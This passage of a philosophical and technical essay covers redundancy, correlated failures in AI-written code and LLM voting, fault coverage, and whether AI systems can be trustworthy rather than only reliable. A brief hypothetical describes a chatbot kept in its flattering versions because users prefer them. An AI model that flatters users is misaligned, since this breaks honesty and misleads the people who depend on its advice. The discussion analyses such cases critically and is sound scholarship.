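The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. For instance, to check whether three points lie on a line, one team could measure an angle and another could calculate the area of the triangle the points form. The second team cannot forget the 180-degree case, because the area is zero for any three points on a line. Its program may have trouble with very small triangles, but the first program need not. Using different methods in this way is called diverse redundancy.

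A designer cannot assume that the covariance is negative, or even zero. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion hours. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, checking this directly would take tens of billions of hours of testing. Designers have good reason to expect fewer shared failures when the programs use different methods, but they cannot infer the rate of joint failure from that difference alone.

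### Programs written by AI

N-version programming was expensive because each version required another team. Large language models can now write extra versions cheaply, and researchers have begun to repeat the earlier experiments with them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents using 23 models. The agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

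Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed.

The averages combine very different kinds of mistake. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the individual failures, but voting could correct most of these because other programs got those inputs right. However, the groups of three that did fail failed on about 416 inputs each on average. This suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes but did little to correct a common one. The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points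 form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where users often most need a backup.

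Models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train their models on overlapping public data and sometimes build them from the same earlier models. It adds that using several models does not protect against an error in the specification. If the specification understates a train's braking distance, every program that follows it correctly will brake too late.

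### Votes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models chose the same wrong answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

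Random choice is an imperfect baseline for measuring the models' diversity, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met might choose the same one. But shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. They also matter when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

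In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

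A simple formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth. If every pair of voters has errors with correlation ρ, the number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the resulting limit on accuracy from a model in which every voter's chance of error depends partly on a shared factor. Suppose each voter is right 80% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half of the variation behind their errors. Even with an unlimited number of voters, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time. The sensor network whose nodes all relied on one faulty survey had an extreme form of this weakness.

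Correlation can also change how many votes a committee should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose thresholds that reduced the expected loss from errors. A simple majority is not always best, because wrongly accepting something may do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Like Moore and Shannon's relays, a committee that approves computer code can make two kinds of error, and requiring more votes for approval makes it less likely to accept bad code but more likely to reject good code.

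### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a system that used voting solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would make more than a thousand mistakes on average.

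Meyerson and colleagues asked a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. For each move, they collected answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and the answers are independent, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ].

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of getting through the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. In the experiment, the system used a lead of three votes and completed all the moves without an error.

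Voting succeeded here even though all the votes came from the same model, the least diverse arrangement in Nogueira and colleagues' tests. The prompt already explained a correct strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to apply it to one position. Its errors were mostly random slips, and asking again usually produced the right answer. If the model had misunderstood the rules, it would probably have given the same wrong answer each time. At a position where the right answer has a probability of only 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce the chance of choosing it to about 23%.

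Meyerson and colleagues also tried to reduce shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which suggested that the model had become confused. When they kept such answers for comparison, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Even with these precautions, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The experiment does not show that voting would work as well on a task that nobody knows how to divide into small steps, or on one where two correct answers can look different and so split the vote.

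### Redundant people

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that having two government departments do the same work, which reformers often regard as wasteful, can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts, as von Neumann had shown for machines. If one office misses a warning, another may notice it. Landau saw this useful redundancy in the American system of government, which has two legislative chambers and divides power between state and federal authorities.

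In 2004, Scott Sagan, who studies accidents and nuclear security, gave three reasons for caution about adding guards to nuclear facilities. One is that a new guard might help a thief. Suppose each guard has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt. The chance of having at least one corrupt guard is 9.5% with 100 guards and 18.1% with 200. Guards work in parallel against an outside intruder, because any one of them may stop him. But if a single corrupt guard can let a thief in, the guards are in series, because security depends on every one of them being honest.

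Sagan's second reason was that people may make less effort when they know that someone else is doing the same job. Suppose an editor working alone catches 90% of serious errors. Two equally careful editors working independently would miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 65%, together they will miss about 12%, which is more than the 10% that one careful editor misses. A pump does not slow down when another pump is installed beside it, so the engineering formulas leave out this effect. An employer can reduce the problem by not telling the editors about each other, or by recording which of them missed an error.

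The third reason was that people may take greater risks once they have a backup. Suppose a ferry company adds a second radar, which halves the chance of a collision on each foggy crossing, and then sails in fog three times as often. It will have 50% more collisions in fog. Devitt's inference from "more reliable" to "more trustworthy" may hold for the ferry's equipment, and a passenger who has to cross in fog has good reason to prefer two radars. But someone in a small boat on the same route can count on the company less than before, because it has used the extra reliability to sail in fog more often.

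## How do adaptability and redundancy affect each other?

A spare held in reserve is useful only if someone or something notices that the main part has failed and switches to the spare. A ferry's second radar doesn't help if the first one freezes and the crew keep steering by its last picture. A system's *fault coverage* is the probability that the failure is noticed and the switch is made. Switching to a spare is also a simple form of adaptation, since the system changes how it works in order to keep doing its job.

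### Noticing the failure and switching

Suppose a part and its identical spare each have reliability *R* and fail independently, and let *c* be the fault coverage. The system works if the main part works, which has probability *R*. It also works if the main part fails, the system switches successfully, and the spare works, which has probability (1 − *R*) × *c* × *R*. The system's reliability is therefore

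*R* + *c*(1 − *R*)*R*.

If *R* is 0.9, this gives 0.99 with perfect coverage, 0.972 with coverage of 0.8, and 0.945 with coverage of 0.5. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut failures from 5.5% to 2.8% without adding any parts.

Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, traces the idea of coverage to researchers at IBM, who defined it as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage and found that it had a "remarkable influence" on reliability. High coverage is hard to achieve because switching to a spare takes several steps. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991), in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, list five: detecting the fault, locating it, isolating it, bringing in the spare and restarting. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, coverage would be only about 77%.

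Redundant information can help with the early steps. For example, a program that multiplies large tables of numbers can add a row or column of totals to each table, so that the result should also contain correct totals. If one row and one column of the result don't match their totals, the error is where they cross. The program can then calculate the correct number by subtracting the other numbers in the row from the row's total. Iyer and colleagues report that checks of this general kind, on computers with many processors, could detect 90–95% of errors and added 10–15% to the running time.

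An undetected failure can also damage parts that still work. Suppose several batteries power an alarm, and any one of them is enough. A battery that short-circuits will drain the others unless a fuse disconnects it. If every failure that the fuses miss disables the whole system, the reliability of *n* batteries is

[1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *R*)]ⁿ − [*c*(1 − *R*)]ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the fuses disconnect every battery that fails. The second term, which is subtracted, is the chance that all the batteries fail and the fuses disconnect them all. With *R* = 0.9, the results are as follows.

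| Number of batteries | Perfect coverage | Coverage of 0.95 | Coverage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 98.1% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.0% | 92.2% |

With a coverage of 0.8, a third battery makes the alarm less reliable, because it adds another possible failure that the fuses might miss. In *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) also warn that too much redundancy can be harmful when coverage is imperfect.

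Some redundant systems don't need to switch to a spare when a part fails. A majority vote can override one wrong answer without anyone working out which part gave it, and a lamp with two bulbs stays lit when one burns out. Redundancy therefore depends on adaptability only when a spare has to take over or the system has to cut off a faulty part.

### Identical copies and different methods

Adaptation, in turn, requires spare resources. A driver who finds a bridge closed can adapt only if there is another road, and a manager can cover for a sick employee only if someone else has the time and knows the work. Identical spares are of limited use because the same fault can disable all of them. In 1996, a guidance unit on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software could not handle a number larger than any it had processed on the earlier Ariane 4. The backup unit ran the same software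 and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, distinguished identical copies from structurally different elements that can perform the same function. They called the second arrangement *degeneracy* and argued that it exists throughout biology. The term is biologists' name for diverse redundancy and does not imply decay. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, added that degenerate parts do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others.

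His biological example is how cells process glucose. Glycolysis mainly releases energy, while the pentose phosphate pathway mainly supplies materials for building other molecules. Each pathway can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects differ. For an engineered example, *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* contrasts a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, whereas the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

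Having different ways to move makes the boat more adaptable as well as more reliable. The oars can move it slowly through a crowded harbour, where sailing would be dangerous, whereas a second engine of the same kind can take it only where the first can. But an identical engine can replace the first with little loss of speed, and the crew need to learn only one set of repairs.

Whitacre also describes a simulation of evolving protein systems. Systems with identical backup proteins withstood mutations well but could produce few new traits. When the researchers replaced the copies with proteins whose functions only partly overlapped, the systems still withstood mutations and produced many more new traits, even though the proteins' combined functions were the same. These results come from the evolution of simulated populations, so they only suggest how one machine or animal might adapt during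 its life.

Overlapping abilities can also make spare capacity useful in places where nobody planned to use it. Suppose a hotel's reception is unusually busy and its laundry is quiet. No laundry worker can run reception, but a waiter can, a cleaner can replace the waiter, and a laundry worker can replace the cleaner. If each of these employees could do only one job, the spare laundry worker couldn't help reception.

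A shared reserve can be efficient too. Suppose each of three departments needs an extra worker on 10% of days, independently of the others. One person who can work in all three is enough on about 97% of days. But if flu leaves all three departments short-staffed at once, that person can help only one. A hotel that replaced three reserve workers with one shared worker would therefore be more vulnerable to shared causes such as flu.

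### When the copies learn

Adaptation can remove the differences that make redundancy useful. Suppose three programs inspect aircraft parts for cracks, and the factory accepts a part if at least two programs approve it. The programs keep learning from the same labelled photographs. If someone has labelled hairline cracks as harmless scratches, all three will learn to approve parts with hairline cracks, and their agreement will be no evidence that those parts are safe.

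If each program learned from separate examples, a mistake in one set would affect only one vote. Suppose a round of learning has a 2% chance of teaching a program to approve cracked parts. The majority would go wrong 2% of the time if all three programs learned the same lesson, but only about 0.12% of the time if they learned independently. However, a useful lesson would no longer spread to all three automatically, so each program would need its own examples of a new kind of crack.

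Separate learning can also make the programs disagree when nothing is wrong. Suppose three controllers steer one driverless car, and a van is blocking the middle of a wide road. One controller has learned to pass on the left, another to pass on the right, and the third to wait. All three actions are safe, but none has a majority. If the car averaged the first two steering angles, it would hit the van.

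Suppose two controllers differ harmlessly in 2% of their decisions and because of a fault in 0.1%. If every difference raises an alarm, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false, and the operators might start to ignore them. The system can treat small differences as agreement, but a wider tolerance also hides more real faults.

The system could avoid this comparison by checking whether each action is acceptable. *Recovery blocks*, which Iyer and colleagues include among the methods for tolerating software faults, do this. The system runs one program and tests its result. If the result fails, the system returns to its earlier state and tries another program. For the car, the test might be whether the planned path stays at least a metre from every obstacle. The programs can then be as different as their designers like, but an error that the test misses will get through no matter how many programs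 there are.

Redundancy can also make learning safer. The factory could let one inspection program learn from new photographs while leaving the other two unchanged. If the first program learned something wrong, the other two would outvote it, and the engineers could undo the change before it spread. During the trial, though, the factory has less protection against other faults, because a mistake by either unchanged program could combine with the first program's error to produce a wrong majority.

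### Faults that nobody notices

A system that keeps working despite its faults gives people less reason to look for them. Suppose either of two pumps can keep a basement dry, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If someone checks both pumps every month and repairs any fault, the chance that both fail in the same month at some point in a year is about 0.12%. If nobody checks them, the chance that both have failed by the end of the year is about 1.3%. The basement stays dry until the second pump fails, so a dry basement doesn't show whether one pump or both still work.

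Computer memory has the same weakness. According to Iyer and colleagues, fast memories commonly use a code that can correct one wrong bit in each stored word but can only detect two. If one bit is permanently faulty, the memory corrects it every time and the user notices nothing. The code then cannot correct a second error in the same word. A record of the corrections would have shown the user beforehand that the word had lost this protection.

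Something similar happens in living things. Whitacre discusses simulations of gene networks in which many mutations had no visible effect. A series of these mutations could make a network almost as different from its original form as a randomly chosen network, while it still produced the same result. The hidden changes affected which new traits a later mutation could produce. This helps a population evolve, but it is a problem for someone who needs a single machine to keep behaving as it did.

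Adaptation can also hide a shrinking margin. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power high over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust by steadily increasing its roll correction, which kept the wings nearly level for a while and made the danger harder to notice. When the correction was no longer enough and the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The other three engines worked throughout, and the crew eventually restarted the fourth. A display of how much roll correction the autopilot was applying could have helped the crew more than having the aircraft held level.

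### When the safeguards fail

Extra machinery for switching can cause failures of its own. Suppose a switch connects either a part or its spare, and the whole system stops if the switch breaks. If the switch has reliability *s* and always chooses correctly when it works, the system's reliability is *sR*(2 − *R*). This is better than a single part without a switch only if

*s* > 1 / (2 − *R*).

The switch must work more than about 91% of the time for a part with a reliability of 0.9, and more than about 99.9% of the time for a part with a reliability of 0.999. A very reliable part therefore needs a switch about as reliable as itself. A vote counter can also fail, and Iyer and colleagues note that designers often use three, with three separate outputs so that the next stage can go on voting.

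They also mention a software fault that paralysed parts of AT&T's telephone network in January 1990. A switching computer reset itself after a minor problem, as designed, and then signalled to its neighbours that it was back in service. A mistake in the program for handling these signals could make a neighbour reset too, and when that neighbour recovered, its own signals could make others reset. All 114 of the network's main switching computers ran the same program, and the disruption lasted about nine hours. The network had plenty of spare routes, but its procedure for recovering from faults spread the problem to the computers that should have taken over.

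### Does reliability require both?

Devitt says that reliability requires features such as adaptability and redundancy. This is wrong as a definition, because a kitchen timer can be reliable without either. If extra strength counts as redundancy, then even simple things have it, such as a steel coat hook that is stronger than it needs to be. But the claim would then no longer be a reason for engineers to add a second component or method, which was the point of Devitt's aircraft examples.

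A thermostat is a less clear case. It is adaptable in a weak sense, because it changes what it does as the room cools. But, as Sifakis notes, it works in surroundings it can fully observe. It doesn't need to handle unfamiliar conditions, and it can be reliable for years without a spare.

Iyer and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a computer reliable, preventing faults and continuing to work despite them. Only the second needs redundancy, and the first can be more effective. A part that fails on average once in a million hours has a reliability of 0.999 over 1,000 hours. Matching that would take sixteen parallel parts that each last 1,000 hours on average, even if they failed independently.

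Devitt's example of the carpenter who starts drinking after his divorce does not support the claim either. The carpenter could become reliable again by staying sober, without becoming more adaptable. If his firm hired a second carpenter, this redundancy would make the firm more reliable but not him, so it matters whether a customer is relying on the firm or on him.

The claim is much more plausible for work where conditions vary widely and repairs are impossible. Devitt discusses the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where robots might have entered the plant to close valves and look for leaks, but Japan had none ready for the job. The American defence research agency DARPA set up a competition in response, but most of the first robots fell over or could not finish tasks that people find simple. To do this work reliably, a robot would have to find its way through wreckage that matched no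 plan. It would probably also need spare parts or alternative ways of moving, because nobody could safely go in to repair it. It would have to combine adaptability with redundancy, since a second arm would not help if the robot kept pulling at the valve with a broken one.

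## Can an autonomous system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

A robot that could find its way through a wrecked reactor and keep working after losing an arm might be reliable enough for an emergency crew to depend on. Philosophers disagree about whether it could also be trustworthy. Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. In Faulkner's predictive sense, a sailor can trust her compass, and hardly anyone denies that a machine can deserve this kind of trust. It is harder to say whether a machine can deserve trust in the fuller sense, in which the trustee ought to do what it is trusted to do and the trustor has grounds for complaint if it does not.

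### The case for reliance only

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes his advice to change "trustworthy AI" to "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. An affective account of trust requires the trustee to have some feeling towards the trustor, such as goodwill, and a normative account requires the trustee to be responsible for its actions. Ryan thinks AI systems meet neither condition. They can meet the conditions of a "rational" account, which requires neither, but he regards that as an account of reliability rather than trust.

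Donati reports two related arguments. Joanna Bryson holds that trust exists only between peers, and that software is not our peer. Fabio Fossa argues that people choose their own ends and so can choose to betray someone, whereas designers give machines their purposes. When a machine fails, its user can therefore be disappointed but not betrayed.

Bryson's condition that trust requires peers is too strict, because a small child can trust her mother. Fossa's argument is more plausible, though it fits a washing machine better than a system that can change its own goals. Sifakis counts such changes as a form of adaptation, but a system can change its goals without making a choice it can answer for.

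Critics of "trustworthy AI" also worry that the phrase will shift responsibility away from people. For example, a bank might blame its program for refusing a loan, as if nobody at the bank had decided to use it. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase, but the bank could blame a program it called "reliable" just as easily.

Ryan's conclusion depends on which account of trustworthiness is correct. It follows from Baier's account if machines have no goodwill, and from Jones's if they cannot treat someone's dependence as a reason to act. It follows less easily from accounts that require no special motive, such as Hawley's.

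### Competence in the machine, integrity in its makers

Devitt accepts that autonomous systems do not care about people or want to protect their own reputations. But she suggests that philosophers may have been wrong to build such attitudes into their models of trust. In the model she takes from management research, trust *T* depends on competence *C* and integrity *I*:

*T* = *f*(*C*, *I*).

She proposes that the machine could have the competence, while the integrity might belong to the engineers, designers and companies behind it. The machine would not have to convey anything about integrity to its users, as long as its makers could honestly report its technical details to experts such as regulators.

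This division handles the robot with the hidden switch well. The robot is competent, but its makers deceived everyone, so nobody should trust it.

Devitt does not say what the function *f* is. An average would be a poor choice. She describes HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as fairly competent but lacking integrity. If HAL scored 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for integrity, an average would give it the same score as a robot that scored 0.5 for both. Taking the lower of the two scores is more sensible, because HAL then gets 0.1 and the other robot gets 0.5.

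A more serious problem is that honest makers can build a system that does something they did not intend. Suppose a company builds a program to pick the best job applicants, but the program learns from old decisions to favour people who went to one school. The makers are honest, and the program may be extremely consistent, yet applicants from other schools cannot count on it. If the makers do not understand what the program has learned, their honesty is also of limited use to a regulator.

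Devitt notes that people often stop trusting a machine after a single mistake, though they forgive similar mistakes in each other. One of her examples is the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, when the car failed to distinguish a truck's reflected light from the light of the sky. The reaction has some justification, because a fault in a program is present in every car that runs the same version. Human drivers make fatal errors of perception all the time, but each error is evidence mainly about the driver who made it.

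If nobody can explain how a system works, people may have to decide whether to trust it from its record alone. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, reports that Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a sound inductive basis, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Baron's view is plausible for competence, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a record is much weaker evidence of a system's aims, as the robot's years of good behaviour show.

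### Lists, motives and commitments

Simion and Kelp argue that a machine can be trustworthy in its own right. They begin by rejecting three other ways to explain how.

Companies and public bodies often define trustworthy AI with a list of desirable features. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, listed seven requirements, including technical robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Simion and Kelp object that a list does not explain why one feature belongs on it and another does not. Even a list that gave the right answer for every familiar system might fail for an unusual one, because it would be based on typical cases rather than on what makes them trustworthy. They also doubt that such lists distinguish a trustworthy system from one that is only reliable.

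They object that accounts based on goodwill or virtue are too closely modelled on human psychology. Some factory robots and self-driving cars are trustworthy and others are not, they argue, and this would remain true if we learned that none of them has goodwill or a character. Ryan would not accept the premise, since he thinks such machines differ only in reliability. The objection will therefore mainly persuade readers who already find it natural to call a car trustworthy.

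Hawley's account looks more promising, because it requires only that an agent avoid unfulfilled commitments. A machine can't promise anything, but we might say that its design commits it to working in a certain way. Simion and Kelp test this idea with an AI system for diagnosing cancer that, because of a design flaw, can't recognise the most ordinary tumours. The system does everything its design specifies, so it has no unfulfilled commitments and counts as no less trustworthy than one that can recognise them. The same would be true if its designers had programmed it to crash whenever an ordinary tumour appeared, because crashing would fulfil a commitment.

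Hawley could answer that some roles commit people to taking on further commitments. Similarly, a cancer detector might be committed to recognising ordinary tumours just because it is a cancer detector. Simion and Kelp reply that this commitment would have to come from a design, and that only particular detectors have designs, not cancer detectors in general. Something other than design must therefore explain what a cancer detector ought to do.

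### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp's explanation relies on functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood. Nobody designed it, but hearts benefited our ancestors by pumping blood, and that benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Philosophers call a function with this kind of history *etiological*. The function sets a standard for the heart, which is malfunctioning if it fails to beat at a normal rate.

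An artefact's *design function* comes from its maker's intentions and does not require success. A flying machine that never left the ground still had the design function of flying. Many artefacts also have etiological functions. Knives have the function of cutting because past knives were useful for cutting, and people kept making them partly for that reason. If the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological one takes priority, because it favours ways of working that reliably achieve the purpose.

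They apply this to the cancer detector as follows:

1. Cancer detectors continue to exist partly because detectors of this kind have recognised tumours.
2. Recognising tumours is therefore an etiological function of cancer detectors.
3. Functions create obligations, so this detector ought to recognise ordinary tumours, whatever its designers intended.
4. It is not disposed to do so, and it is therefore less trustworthy than a normal detector.

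The rest of their account of trustworthiness then applies to machines unchanged. It also gives a reason for the lists of desirable features, since a feature belongs on a given system's list if the system needs it to meet its obligations. A credit-scoring program, for instance, should be explainable because applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, who would understand little of it. That seems right for the mathematics, but a doctor may need to know which part of a scan led to the diagnosis before she recommends surgery.

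Engineers also measure reliability against a required function, but the manufacturer can set that requirement, whereas an etiological function does not depend on the manufacturer's specification. For example, a manufacturer could leave ordinary tumours out of its specification and then truthfully report that its detector is 100% reliable.

However, this protection requires a history, and the first machine of a new kind has only a design function. If its designers left out something essential, Simion and Kelp have no history to appeal to, so the problem of bad design returns for the machines users know least about.

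### Whom does the function serve?

A machine can perform its function perfectly and still be bad for its users. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives the example of YouTube's recommender system, which its makers optimised to keep people watching and so bring in advertising revenue. Carter cites research that links the system to disproportionate recommendations of conspiracy videos.

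He presents Simion and Kelp with a dilemma. If they count every kind of function, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If they count only *representational* functions, such as identifying tumours or faces accurately, the recommender would not qualify as trustworthy, but neither would many systems that seem unobjectionable, such as AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that writes code. Its makers optimised it to produce useful programs, not accurate descriptions of the world.

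In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to Carter and three other critics. They count every kind of function, and they accept that the recommender is maximally trustworthy *at keeping people watching* if it is as strongly disposed as possible to do so. It is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He may be a trustworthy gang member, even though what he does is abhorrent.

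The comparison shows that the reply is incomplete, because Kelp and Simion's formula specifies a task but not a trustor. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but nobody would tell his victim that he is trustworthy. Similarly, YouTube can count on its recommender to serve YouTube's purposes, but a viewer cannot count on it for accurate information. The omission makes little difference for a knife, since the person who needs to trust it usually benefits when it does its job, but it matters a great deal when a company designs a system to serve itself at its users' expense.

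Rune Nyrup, another of the critics, proposed a different source for a machine's obligations. As Kelp and Simion describe his view, an AI system that takes a humanlike role in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis, has obligations that come from the norms that should govern that practice. Kelp and Simion object that machines have also replaced people in factories, yet it is implausible that moral norms apply to a machine tool. They think moral norms apply to us, so if a recommender spreads conspiracy theories, we have a reason to change it, or to use it cautiously or not at all, but this does not bear on how trustworthy the recommender is.

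This division works better for machine tools than for a robot that replaces a surgeon. Patients could count on the surgeon to stop if something unexpected happened. If the hospital replaces her with a robot whose functions do not include stopping, patients lose that protection, whether we say that the robot ought to stop or that the hospital ought not to use a robot that doesn't. We could truthfully call the robot trustworthy at making incisions, but that description would leave out the lost protection.

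### Do functions create obligations?

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer creating a woman who is mentally inclined to spend her life navigating vehicles and who survives because of her skill. She has something like a design function and an etiological one, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi concludes that a satellite navigation device doesn't acquire such an obligation merely because someone programmed it to navigate and its success explains its survival.

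Choi considers some answers on Simion and Kelp's behalf. One is that a device with a positive attitude towards navigating well would be irrational not to navigate, but this would show only that navigating is rational for it, not obligatory. Another relies on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, which it could do by being useful. That answer fails for a device that will survive whether or not it is useful.

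Kelp and Simion reply that a functional item ought to fulfil its function only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device that nobody ever installs in a car violates no obligation. This does not answer Choi's example, because his navigator is healthy, skilled and has vehicles to guide. A better reply might be that "ought" here refers only to a standard of working properly, as when a doctor says that a heart ought to beat regularly. Such a standard can apply to the navigator's skill without giving her a duty.

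If a machine's "obligations" are only standards for working properly, its user has less reason to feel wronged when it fails. That account is still useful for judging machines, but the trustworthiness it describes is less like the kind we attribute to friends.

Choi's other objection is that a system can do more than it has to. Suppose devices A and B are equally disposed to navigate, but only A has an obligation to. He thinks B is at least as trustworthy as A, and perhaps more so. Kelp and Simion reply that most philosophers who write about such generous acts think people have some kind of obligation to perform them, but either nobody may enforce it or people have an excuse for not meeting it. They add that some extras make no difference to trustworthiness. If two nurseries have identical records, but one gives each child a sticker on Fridays, a parent may prefer that one without thinking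 it more trustworthy.

The sticker example is convincing. Kelp and Simion could also say that device B navigates reliably, but that a driver would have no grounds for complaint if it stopped giving directions, since navigating was never its function.

### When functions change

Choi also imagines an AI system general enough to acquire new functions by interacting with its surroundings. He stipulates that these are neither design functions nor etiological ones, so the system would have no obligation to fulfil them, although doing so might still help people in need.

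On Simion and Kelp's account, such a function could later become obligatory. Suppose a hotel's cleaning robots learn to alert the staff when a guest has collapsed. At first this is a welcome extra, but after a few years the hotel buys more robots partly because of the alerts, and employs fewer people at night. The alerts then help to explain why the hotel keeps the robots, so they have become an etiological function. If a software update removed them, the robots would be less trustworthy, even if nobody had mentioned alerts in the design. This seems right, because by then guests depend on the alerts. It is unclear exactly when the extra became an obligation, but the same is true of many human customs.

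Functions can also change for the worse. Suppose designers intend a chatbot to give honest advice, but users prefer the versions that flatter them, so the company keeps those versions. Flattery now helps explain why the chatbot exists. If flattery has become an etiological function, it takes priority over the designers' intention, and the chatbot is more trustworthy the more it flatters.

Simion and Kelp could answer that an effect counts as a function only if it has benefited people, and that flattery pleases people without benefiting them. This is plausible, but then history alone cannot determine a system's function. Someone also has to decide what counts as a benefit and whose benefit counts, which was the difficulty with the recommender.

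### Betrayal and networks

The philosopher Fei Song defended the goodwill account against Simion and Kelp. As Kelp and Simion present her argument, trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, so if people can trust AI, then AI can betray them, which is implausible. She accepts that current AI is at best reliable. But AI systems belong to networks that include people, and she thinks we can and should trust a network if its members with goodwill are trustworthy and its other parts are reliable.

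Kelp and Simion are not sure that betrayal by AI is so implausible. They distinguish two kinds of expectation. In Hawley's example, people can predict that a colleague will bring too much lunch again, but they are not entitled to demand it. When norms require someone to do something, others are entitled to expect it in a stronger sense. An AI system is subject to norms that come from its functions, so its users can have this stronger kind of expectation. Kelp and Simion also point out that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust an old one that has not passed a safety test for years. Anyone who denies that artefacts can be trusted has to explain why people speak this way.

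By the same reasoning, though, a shelf's function is to hold books, so its owner is entitled to expect it to hold them. If that is enough for betrayal, the usual illustration of the difference between trust and reliance no longer works. The owner's complaint seems instead to be against whoever made or sold the shelf. Ordinary talk about cars also fits predictive trust.

Kelp and Simion also make a practical argument. Some AI systems already diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients will suffer if they do not trust these systems. An account on which AI can be trustworthy only in the distant future, when machines might have wills, does not help these patients. However, the benefits of trusting a system do not show that it is trustworthy. If the diagnoses are accurate, doctors can tell patients so, and a patient can rely on a diagnosis without deciding whether the machine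 has obligations.

Their objection to Song's network is stronger. An institution can treat a group of people unjustly even though everyone in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. The company whose program favours applicants from one school might be an example. Well-meaning people and reliable machines therefore do not guarantee that an institution deserves trust. The same objection applies equally to Devitt's proposal to look for integrity in the makers, unless that proposal is qualified.

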